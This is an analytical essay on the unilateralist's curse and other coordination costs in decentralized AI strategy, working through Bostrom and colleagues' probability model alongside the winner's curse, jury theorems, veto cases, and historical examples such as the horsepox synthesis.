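# The unilateralist's curse and other coordination costs of decentralized AI strategy

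## What are the coordination costs of a decentralized AI strategy?

AI strategy covers the large choices about artificial intelligence: how fast to improve it, which systems to release and to whom, which research to pay for, what laws to pass and what to tell the public. No single body makes these choices for the world. Companies make some of them and governments others, while investors, campaigners and individual researchers make the rest, often without asking one another. A decentralized strategy is the overall course that results when many actors each choose their own plan and nobody directs the whole. (The word "strategy" is a little generous, since it may be that nobody intended the result.)

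A coordination cost is a loss that arises because actors with broadly shared aims decide separately, and that a joint decision could have avoided. For example, two well-meaning charities might fund the same study and leave a more urgent question unfunded. If two companies want incompatible things, one company's loss to the other is not a coordination cost. A loss also doesn't count if a joint decision would have gone wrong in the same way, as when a committee would have approved the same dangerous product.

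### Who decides, and why nobody directs them

The most visible actors are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each sets its own timetable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and put off the main training of its next model by six weeks. Its rivals did not have to agree to the delay or match it.

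Other developers publish open weights, which are the numerical parameters of a model. Once published, the weights can't be recalled, and anyone can download them. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a defence of open models, reports a narrower gap for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It places the model within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost. On either estimate, one company's decision to publish gives people everywhere access to fairly recent capabilities.

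Governments write laws and control exports. Investors and foundations decide which companies and safety research to fund, and advocacy groups press for bans, openness or speed. Employees also act independently. In July 2026, 1,171 people working at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which means slowing capability improvements, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. In September, one Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Within days, the heads of several rival companies were calling for slower development (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The timing suggests that a single employee can matter, though it does not prove that the resignation caused the calls.

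The US government could in principle direct the AI companies on its soil, but so far it has mostly chosen not to. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. As of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

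A company cannot fill the gap alone. Of the steps Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic, which he heads, could take one by itself, another needed the whole industry, and the last needed governments across the world, including authoritarian ones. He noted that even within the industry, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *Pacing the Frontier* points to a more basic obstacle, which is that the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist.

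The absence of a director is partly an accident, but some people also defend it because they distrust anyone who might take the job. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and remarked that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed a later version of Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford to follow but startups can't. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that central control over access to advanced models could leave power with a few companies and US agencies.

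### Four costs

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act for all, because whoever is most optimistic about the action decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach. One player thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach beforehand and does so, even though all the others disagree.

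In their historical example, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, reportedly believing that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Uncoordinated releases of AI capabilities often follow the pattern of the unilateralist's curse. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine a research team eager to publish an AI system with biological research skills. Publication would speed up research and might save lives, but someone could also repurpose the system to develop bioweapons. If several teams have such a system, the least cautious one decides for everyone whether it is released. Built-in safeguards offer limited protection once the weights are public because, as *Beyond the Binary*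 (2026) points out, other people can retrain the model to bypass them. Releases still deserve separate treatment from the curse, because developers also release for commercial reasons and several releases that each look harmless may add up to a change that no one has assessed.

The most familiar coordination cost is duplicated effort. Two AI laboratories that keep their work secret may run the same safety experiment while a different one goes undone.

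Groups that worry about the same danger send mixed messages when they tell the public and its representatives to do different things about it. Some contradictory messages only reflect different outlooks. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against the coordinated slowdown that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported. Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI than they are.

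People who fear much the same thing from AI can still give opposite advice. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes a dispute over "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the proposal that employees who think their company is recklessly building something catastrophic should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. The writer Scott Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a third course, in which one company pauses and then resumes if the others do not follow. A legislator who listened to all of them would hear that employees should leave, that careful companies should hurry, and that one company should pause for now.

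| Cost | Example | What each actor decides | What the others suffer | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | One player tells the coach about the surprise party | Whether to speak | The whole team loses the surprise | No |
| Uncoordinated release | One team publishes the weights of a model with biological skills | Whether, when and how to release | Exposure to a risk they had rejected | No, because copies remain |
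| Duplicated effort | Two laboratories run the same experiment in secret | What to work on | A useful experiment goes undone | Partly: they can stop, but the time is gone |
| Mixed public messages | Worried experts give legislators opposite advice | What to say in public | Listeners may discount all of them | Partly: speakers can change their message, but people may remember the old one |

The last column affects how much caution each case deserves. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also operates, in a milder form, when people can reverse an action. The group then wastes resources on undoing the mistake, or members who disagree keep undoing each other's work.

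### Three causes that people often confuse

Behind these costs lie three different causes, and in argument people slide from one to another.

One source of coordination costs is honest disagreement about what is good for all, which causes the unilateralist's curse. The examples of the party, the rabbits and the published model don't require anyone to mean harm. In the formal model that Bostrom and colleagues built, every agent acts for the common good, but each estimates the value of an action with some error, and one overestimates it by enough to act.

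Another coordination cost comes from conflict of interest. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by pressing its own advantage, whatever the other does. Both therefore do so, and they end up worse off than if both had held back.

Connor Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that the frontier developers seem to see a slowdown as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage of it. Both companies were then preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman had just said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI stocks fell in the week of the calls for restraint.

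The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is slightly loose, and that is a reason for hope. In a strict, one-off prisoner's dilemma, assurance would be useless, because a company certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing ahead. If assurance is really what the companies lack, then each would prefer joint restraint to winning a race, and the problem is mistrust. Craig Martin and Kelly (2026) are similarly hopeful about the contest between the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Judging by the current race, many people in both industry and government disagree.

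The remaining cause, which explains most duplication, is ignorance of what others are doing. The two guests who brought the same salad agreed about dinner and had no quarrel, but they had not talked about what each would bring.

The causes are easier to tell apart if we imagine that every actor knew all about the others' work and plans. The two laboratories would divide the experiments between them. The race would continue, since a company that sees its rival pressing ahead has more reason to do the same. The disagreement over the party would probably continue too, because Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion.

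Even if every actor cared only about the common good, the unilateralist's curse and the duplication of work would remain unchanged. Actors would have much less reason to race, but perhaps still some, because a company can sincerely believe that the world is safer if it develops advanced AI first.

That last possibility makes real cases hard to sort. Huamani and Chan note that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, and list competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated effort. But a company that keeps going because it wants the market will make the same public statement as one that trusts its own carefulness, and the people inside may not know which motive is driving their company. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same difficulty about vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Some vetoes presumably serve national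 interests, while others may express an honest view of what would do most good, but governments tend to defend both kinds in the language of the common good.

A single case can involve all three causes. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He correctly guessed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but he did not know who they were or what they would do. At first he decided to tell no one because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

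### Why the remedies differ

Each cause needs a different remedy. Ignorance is the easiest to fix, because people can tell each other what they are working on or somebody can keep a list. Honest disagreement needs a rule about whose judgment counts, such as a vote, an institution with authority to decide, or a personal habit of extra caution before acting alone. Conflict of interest needs a change in what each party stands to gain and a way to check that the others are keeping their word. In November 2026, Amodei concluded that for AI companies, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

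A remedy for one cause can fail or do damage when people apply it to another. Bostrom and colleagues ask only people acting for the common good to become less ready to act alone, so a company racing for market share can accept their argument and keep racing. A binding treaty would be far more than is needed to stop two laboratories from repeating an experiment. More openness can also be unsafe, because news of a rival's progress may speed up a race. In Rotblat's case, sharing the information could not have settled what to do, because the decision was whether to share it.

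The benefits of independent action deserve as much weight as the costs. Joint decisions take time, and they can be wrong for everyone at once. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* states the belief that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, a view that also suits a company that wants room to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a more specific benefit, that one company's example can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source and offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on companies being free to adopt different practices.

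Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures.

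## Why do well-meaning people acting separately do too much?

Suppose twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Every government studies the question honestly and wants what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that cooling would do more harm than good. One disagrees and goes ahead, lowering the average temperature by almost a degree for everybody.

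Bostrom and colleagues use this imaginary case to introduce the unilateralist's curse. The country that acts might be right, but if it is wrong, it need not have been reckless or selfish. A simple probability calculation shows that a mistake of this kind becomes more likely with every additional country that could make it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas first set out the calculation in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and kept it almost unchanged in the 2016 article.

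### The model

Suppose that N people (or companies, or countries) could each carry out some project. Its true value to the world is V*, which is positive if the project does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. The value is the same whoever carries the project out. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate of it, V* + d, where d is that person's error. Errors can be positive or negative, and each person's error is independent of everyone else's. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero, and otherwise does nothing.

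Now take a project that is in fact harmful, so that V* is below zero. A person wrongly acts when V* + d is above zero, which means that d is greater than −V*. In other words, the error has to be large enough to hide the harm. If F(x) stands for the probability that an error is x or less, the chance that any given person makes this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

With the remaining probability, 1 − p, the person correctly holds back. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N people hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The project goes ahead unless everyone holds back, so the chance that it goes ahead is

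P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To get numerical results, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Value is therefore measured in units of the typical error, so when V* = −1, the project's harm is about the size of the typical error in judging its value.

For such a project F(1) is about 0.841, so a single person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. (In the article, the chance passes 50% at four people, but the formula gives 49.9% there, so it takes five.) With ten people the chance is 82%, and with the twenty countries it is 97%, even though each of the twenty still has an 84% chance of getting the answer right.

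The curse is much weaker when the harm is more obvious. At V* = −2, where the harm is twice the typical error, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead is only 11%, and it takes 31 people to raise that chance above half. At V* = −3 it takes more than 500. Someone almost always goes ahead with a project that is only slightly harmful, but it does little damage. For five people, the expected loss (the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens) is greatest when V* is close to −1.

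The curse can also apply to the worst disasters, because the size of a harm matters only relative to the uncertainty about it. A potential catastrophe that experts find very hard to assess could have a value of −1 just as easily as a minor harm could.

In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P keeps rising towards 1 as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. In that case, nobody can make a large enough mistake. Errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum size, but real errors might.

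The same errors rarely block beneficial projects. If V* = +1, each of five people wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but the chance that all five do so and the project doesn't happen is about one in ten thousand. One person's excessive optimism is enough for a harmful project to go ahead, but one person's excessive caution doesn't stop a beneficial one, since someone else will act.

This asymmetry means that extra people can make things worse even though they also carry out some good projects that others would have passed up. With 100 beneficial projects worth +1 each and 100 harmful ones worth −1 each, one person deciding alone would carry out about 84 of the good ones and 16 of the bad, for a net gain of 68. Five people who can each act independently would carry out practically all the good ones and about 58 of the bad, for a net gain of only 42. But if good projects were more than about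 2.6 times as common as equally large bad ones, the five would do better than the one.

### The winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues relate their result to a problem in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) traces that problem to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on the same piece of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts. Some experts guess too high and others too low. Even if the guesses are right on average, the company with the highest guess tends to bid most and may well pay more than the oil is worth.

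More competitors make this worse. The three engineers remarked that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others, but should feel "ill" about beating fifty.

The effect is easy to produce in a classroom. In an experiment described by Thaler, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students at Boston University. The students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, without knowing the value. Their average guess was $5.13, so as a group they were too pessimistic. But the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average.

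In another set of experiments, by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five student bidders usually made a profit. Groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, although a model of rational bidding predicted a profit of $4.68. The students had bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have bid more cautiously. Kagel and Levin later worked with Douglas Dyer on auctions in which the lowest bid wins, as in building contracts, and found that managers of construction firms did no better than students.

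Evidence from real oil auctions is harder to interpret. One analysis that Thaler cites covered 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money overall, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. So there is reasonable evidence that companies bid too much, but weaker evidence that they lost money as a result.

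A rational bidder asks what the oil is probably worth given that everyone else thought it was worth less, and bids accordingly. Someone in a unilateralist situation can reason similarly and require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. The experiments suggest that few people do this unprompted, even with their own money at stake.

The unilateralist's curse differs from the winner's curse in two ways. An auction normally has a winner, whereas in the model of Bostrom and colleagues nobody acts if every estimate is below zero. Also, a bidder wants to make a profit, while the unilateralist wants to benefit everyone. This second difference probably makes the unilateralist's mistakes harder to correct. A company that keeps overpaying will see it in its accounts or go bankrupt, but when a unilateralist makes a mistake, most of the loss falls on other people.

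Thaler also describes a milder version of the winner's curse, in which the winner makes a profit but a smaller one than expected. Something similar happens with good projects. If a project's true value V* is +1 and five people estimate it, the highest estimate will average about +2.2. The most enthusiastic supporter of a worthwhile project will therefore usually find it less valuable than they expected.

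### Why a larger group judges better and acts worse

Adding people makes the outcome worse, which may seem odd because people often say that many heads are better than one. The best-known formal argument for that idea is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance, better than a half, of picking the correct option, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (with odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

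Bostrom and colleagues call their result the "obverse" of this theorem. They describe the theorem a little loosely, in terms of the group's average estimate, whereas Condorcet's result is about votes. But averages behave similarly. Independent errors tend to cancel out, so the average of many estimates is usually closer to the truth than a single estimate.

The highest estimate, by contrast, tends to move further from the true value as the group grows. Each new member is another person who might badly overestimate the project's value, and the other members' estimates don't cancel out that error. The table applies the same assumptions as before to a harmful project with V* = −1.

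| People in the group | Typical error of the average estimate | Highest estimate, on average | Chance that a majority favours the project | Chance that at least one person acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.15 | 7% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.45 | +0.16 | 3% | 58% |
| 9 | 0.33 | +0.49 | 0.7% | 79% |

A group of nine therefore has excellent information about this project. If its members voted, they would reject it more than 99 times out of 100. If they each act on their own judgment, the project still goes ahead almost four times out of five, because the outcome depends only on the person with the highest estimate.

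Both results rely on independent errors, and real people's errors are seldom fully independent. In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups become infallible, because shared influences, such as misleading evidence or even the heat of the room, can mislead all the voters at once. Shared errors weaken the curse too. If everyone makes the same mistakes, adding a twentieth person does not make an error more likely, although the first person may still be wrong.

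### What the curse does not require

The people in the model are neither selfish nor biased. Bostrom and colleagues point out in the working paper that selfishness would add a further problem. A selfish person may act because the project benefits them at other people's expense, or may overestimate what they will gain.

Individual bias is a separate problem. If people are generally too optimistic, even one person deciding alone will often make a mistake, and the curse adds to that risk. Pessimism gives some protection, but too little if the group is large enough. Suppose everyone tends to undervalue projects by 1, the size of a typical error. One person then carries out our harmful project (V* = −1) only 2% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 11% in a group of five and 90% in a group of a hundred.

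Pessimism can also turn the curse into a benefit. With the same bias, one person considering a good project (V* = +1) would act only half the time. With five such people, the chance that at least one acts is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may usefully offset excessive caution, but suspect that such cases are rare. How rare they are depends on how cautious real people are, which the model doesn't specify.

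The action does not have to be irreversible either. If the country that released the sulphate particles could remove them at a tenth of the original harm, and somebody noticed the mistake immediately, the expected loss would fall by nine tenths. But harm can occur before anyone notices the mistake.

### Spoiler cases

When a project needs everybody's consent, a single refusal can block it. Bostrom and colleagues introduce this problem with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promises to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr has to stay. The same problem can arise with a rehearsal that cannot start until the whole cast arrives, or a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it.

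In a spoiler case any one member can block a joint action. The model works as before with the signs reversed, so the outcome now depends on the lowest estimate. Take a beneficial project with V* = +1 and five people who each have a veto. Each has a probability of F(−1), or 16%, of wrongly judging the project harmful and vetoing it. The chance of at least one veto is 1 − (1 − 0.159)^5, which is 58%. So the group blocks a good project exactly as often as five independent actors would carry out an equally bad one. However, a harmful project with V* = −1 goes ahead only if all five misjudge it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

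China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto on the United Nations Security Council. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out of the United Nations. In 2011 the council voted on a draft resolution demanding that Israel stop all settlement activity in occupied Palestinian territory. According to UN News' *United States vetoes Security Council resolution on Israeli settlements*, more than 120 of the 192 member states co-sponsored the draft and 14 of the council's 15 members voted for it. The United States defeated it by voting against it.

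The American ambassador, Susan Rice, defended the veto as a way of protecting peace talks. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, she said the draft "risks hardening the positions of both sides" and could encourage them to stay out of negotiations. If that was the real reason, the case fits the model, because the permanent members wanted a good outcome for everyone and the one with the lowest estimate of the resolution's value prevailed. The model also predicts that a lone veto is likely. When five people with vetoes block a good project of this size, only one of them has vetoed it about 69% of the time.

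The case illustrates how much power a veto gives to the most negative opinion. It doesn't show that the United States was wrong. One government can be right when fourteen others disagree, and the United States may also have been protecting an ally.

Economists studied both kinds of error long before anyone named the unilateralist's curse. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must. The first accepts more bad projects and the second rejects more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz also noted that as more people can approve a project alone, the chance that someone accepts it approaches certainty, whether it is good or bad. Like the curse, their result depends only on honest mistakes.

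Some rules fall between letting anyone act alone and letting anyone veto. The next table shows what happens when five people judge a project, with the same errors as before, and a given number of them must agree.

| Consents needed, out of five | Chance that a good project (V* = +1) goes ahead | Chance that a harmful project (V* = −1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can start it) | 99.99% | 58% |
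| 2 | 99.7% | 18% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 82% | 0.3% |
| 5 (anyone can block it) | 42% | 0.01% |

Requiring more consents always prevents some bad projects but also blocks some good ones, a trade-off that *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) examines in detail. The share of good projects lost varies widely. Moving from one consent to two prevents more than two thirds of the harmful projects and blocks hardly any good ones. Moving from four to five blocks about half of the remaining good projects and prevents only a handful of bad ones.

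If the only choice is between letting anyone act and letting anyone block, Sah and Stiglitz offer a test for the case of two people. If the projects they disagree about would do more good than harm on average, either person should be free to go ahead. Otherwise, both should have to agree. When people are equally likely to misjudge good and bad projects, as in the table above, a disagreement is no evidence of which person is right, so the choice depends on what sort of projects tend to come up. If they are mostly beneficial, freedom to act does better, despite the curse. If harmful ones are more common, or do much more damage than the good ones do good, the veto is safer.

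## When does the curse apply to real decisions?

The five people in the model make independent mistakes, want the same thing and act on their own first estimate. Each of them could act from the start, and if none of them does, nothing happens. Real decisions rarely meet all of these assumptions.

### Shared mistakes

People who read the same studies and trained with the same teachers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source that affects everybody, such as a misleading experiment, and the other half is independent of everyone else's. The errors of any two people then have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how this correlation affects the earlier example of a harmful project with V* = −1.

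| Correlation between errors | At least one of 5 people acts | At least one of 20 people acts | A majority of 5 favours the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 65% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If five people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%. That is lower than the 58% for independent errors but still far above the 16% for one person deciding alone. Correlated errors also make voting less accurate, so people who share their mistakes gain less by consulting one another.

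A head count can hide this sharing. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a country where 90% of people take their opinion on some question from the same guru. An action the guru favours would look like the majority's will, although it rests on one person's judgment. The other 10% would look like the unilateralists, even if they followed many different teachers and all agreed that the guru was wrong.

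People's mistakes probably differ most when the danger is greatest. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, observes that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on the choice of model, and different people reach very different conclusions.

### Do people allow for the curse?

In the model, nobody considers why the others are holding back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* analyses what happens if they do, using game theory from Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Suppose several scientists must each decide whether to publish a discovery that could help or harm the world. One of them favours publication, but notices that her decision matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others must all think publishing is a bad idea, and her judgement is no better than theirs, so she stays silent. Then she realises that the others will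 have reasoned the same way. She can't infer their opinions from their silence, so she may as well follow her own and publish.

The argument keeps returning to its starting point. One way to settle it is for each scientist who favours publication to publish with some low probability.

Suppose any of fifteen scientists can publish a paper that is equally likely to do good or harm. Each has a 75% chance of judging correctly which it will do, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If each scientist follows their own opinion, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If they reason carefully but without consulting each other, the stable solution is for a scientist who favours publication to go ahead only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a useful one fails to appear 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

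The evidence on whether real people reason like this is mixed. The essay cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms in federal auctions bid quite rationally, and Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), whose experimental jurors partly followed the strategic logic. These results are more encouraging than those from the classroom auctions Thaler described.

Direct experiments on the unilateralist's curse are recent. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight, with 1,518 participants in total, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imaginary scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In one of the games, as described in Baldava's computer simulation of it, *Unilateralist*, a prize of a cent or a dollar is in box A or box B. Each player privately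 receives a hint and the probability that it is correct. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B. In a larger group, players should demand a more reliable hint before insisting on B.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often acted when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might have had better information. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to act when acting looked worthwhile. Overall they still acted too often, but fear of blame reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Answers to scenarios and games played for a dollar are only a rough guide to what a minister or a laboratory head would do. Still, the experiments suggest that the curse doesn't arise only among unrealistically naive agents.

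### Different values

Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives, which spread an altered gene through almost all the offspring of a wild population and might make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Two biologists could agree on every fact about a gene drive, including the number of lives it would save and the risk to other species, and still disagree about whether to release it, because one cares mostly about the lives and the other cares more about leaving wild populations alone.

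*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists shared goals as a condition for the curse. If people disagree about an action only because their values differ, nobody has overestimated anything. The person whose values most favour the action still decides for everyone, and the others may well resent it. But that person no longer has the usual reason for caution, which is that they are probably the one who made a mistake. They need another reason to hold back, such as fairness to those who will live with the result.

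### Who is able to act, and who would act anyway

In the model, everyone is able to act, but in practice people often have to acquire that ability, and those who do are usually the ones who liked the idea. Suppose a hundred laboratories consider our harmful project, and each would need a year to build the equipment. About 16 wrongly judge it worthwhile and start building. A year later, only those 16 have the equipment, so a survey of the laboratories able to carry out the project would find unanimous support.

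Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for votes among those able to act, because such a vote leaves out everyone who rejected the idea early on. Agreement among people who have already invested in a project is weak evidence that it is a good one. Leaving out the others also makes the group seem smaller than it is. The 16 laboratories may think of themselves as a small circle of experts, but the errors of all hundred matter.

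Another assumption is that nothing happens if everybody in the group holds back. Often somebody else would have done the same thing a little later. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of the machine gun. If its inventor hadn't invented it, the world would have had machine guns slightly later, so the harm of inventing them was only the harm of having them sooner. The same is true of the benefits. The commenter adds that this is less comforting for inventions that could end human history, because with those it matters whether they arrive at all.

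The argument from inevitability is easy to abuse. Each of the twenty countries considering sulphates could truthfully say there is a 96% chance that one of the other nineteen would act anyway. If they all treated that as permission, none would hold back. If nobody else would have acted for many years, the others may have considered the idea and rejected it.

### Four historical cases

Thomas Austin's rabbits did enormous damage. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* puts the rabbit population at 600 million by the late 1940s, by which time long government fences had mostly failed to contain it. But the case illustrates the curse less neatly than Bostrom and colleagues suggest, because many other people also brought rabbits to Australia. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, settlers had brought domestic breeds since 1788, with only some local spread. The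 University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* reports that there were numerous introductions, and that Austin's single batch from south-west England set off the invasion. The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever carries it out, but here the value depended on whose rabbits were introduced.

There is also little sign that a vote would have stopped Austin. Rabbit-Free Australia quotes the local newspaper, the Geelong Advertiser, which praised his new animals and warned only about his hares, which died within a fortnight. If most colonists were equally unworried about rabbits, a joint decision would have led to the same mistake.

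The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism is a clearer example of one party overriding the rest. Until the late 1970s, as far as anyone knew, only four governments understood the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and decided to publish it. They accepted that this could help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but believed that secrecy did more harm by letting a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. In 1979 the US government obtained a temporary court order against the article, but the magazine eventually published it.

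The magazine and the governments may have differed in values as much as in estimates, since governments have their own reasons to like secrecy. The staff also went looking for the secret and found it in public sources, so other people could probably have done the same. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

Joseph Rotblat's decision to tell colleagues about the chain reaction fits the assumption of good intentions better. Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that other physicists had kept quiet for similar reasons. But because others were doing similar experiments, his silence might have gained only a little time. Many of the people he might have consulted probably shared his main error, an exaggerated fear of a German bomb. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had also underestimated how likely the United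 States was to use the bomb offensively.

The horsepox synthesis is the closest match of the four. In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered for about $100,000. Horsepox does not make people ill, but the same methods could in principle recreate the closely related smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global vaccination campaign eradicated it. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine.

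Evans belonged to the World Health Organization committee that oversees research on the last smallpox stocks. He told the committee about the experiment in November 2016, after the horsepox virus had been synthesized. Another member, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, later called the experiment "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Inglesby objected in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that nobody had sought the committee's approval for work with global risks. Noyce and Evans replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they had informed the WHO of their research interests and obtained every approval their institution required. They had also asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

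Wider consultation might have made the experiment unnecessary. NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox, and that Evans had known this since 2014. He did not pursue it because he worried that some forgotten restriction might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. The head of Tonix said he had not known the sample was available, and would not have wanted the synthesis if he had.

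Publication was a second unilateralist situation because, as Inglesby points out, many journals may refuse a paper but it takes only one to publish it. Two leading journals rejected the paper. Inglesby and others wrote to a third, PLOS One, urging it not to publish, but its review panel of about seven people had discussed the paper by email and approved it without consulting outside security experts. The panel decided jointly, but a joint decision offers little protection if its members share a blind spot. The chair was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well, and the editor of another journal complained to NPR that such expertise does not equip people to judge how others might misuse a result.

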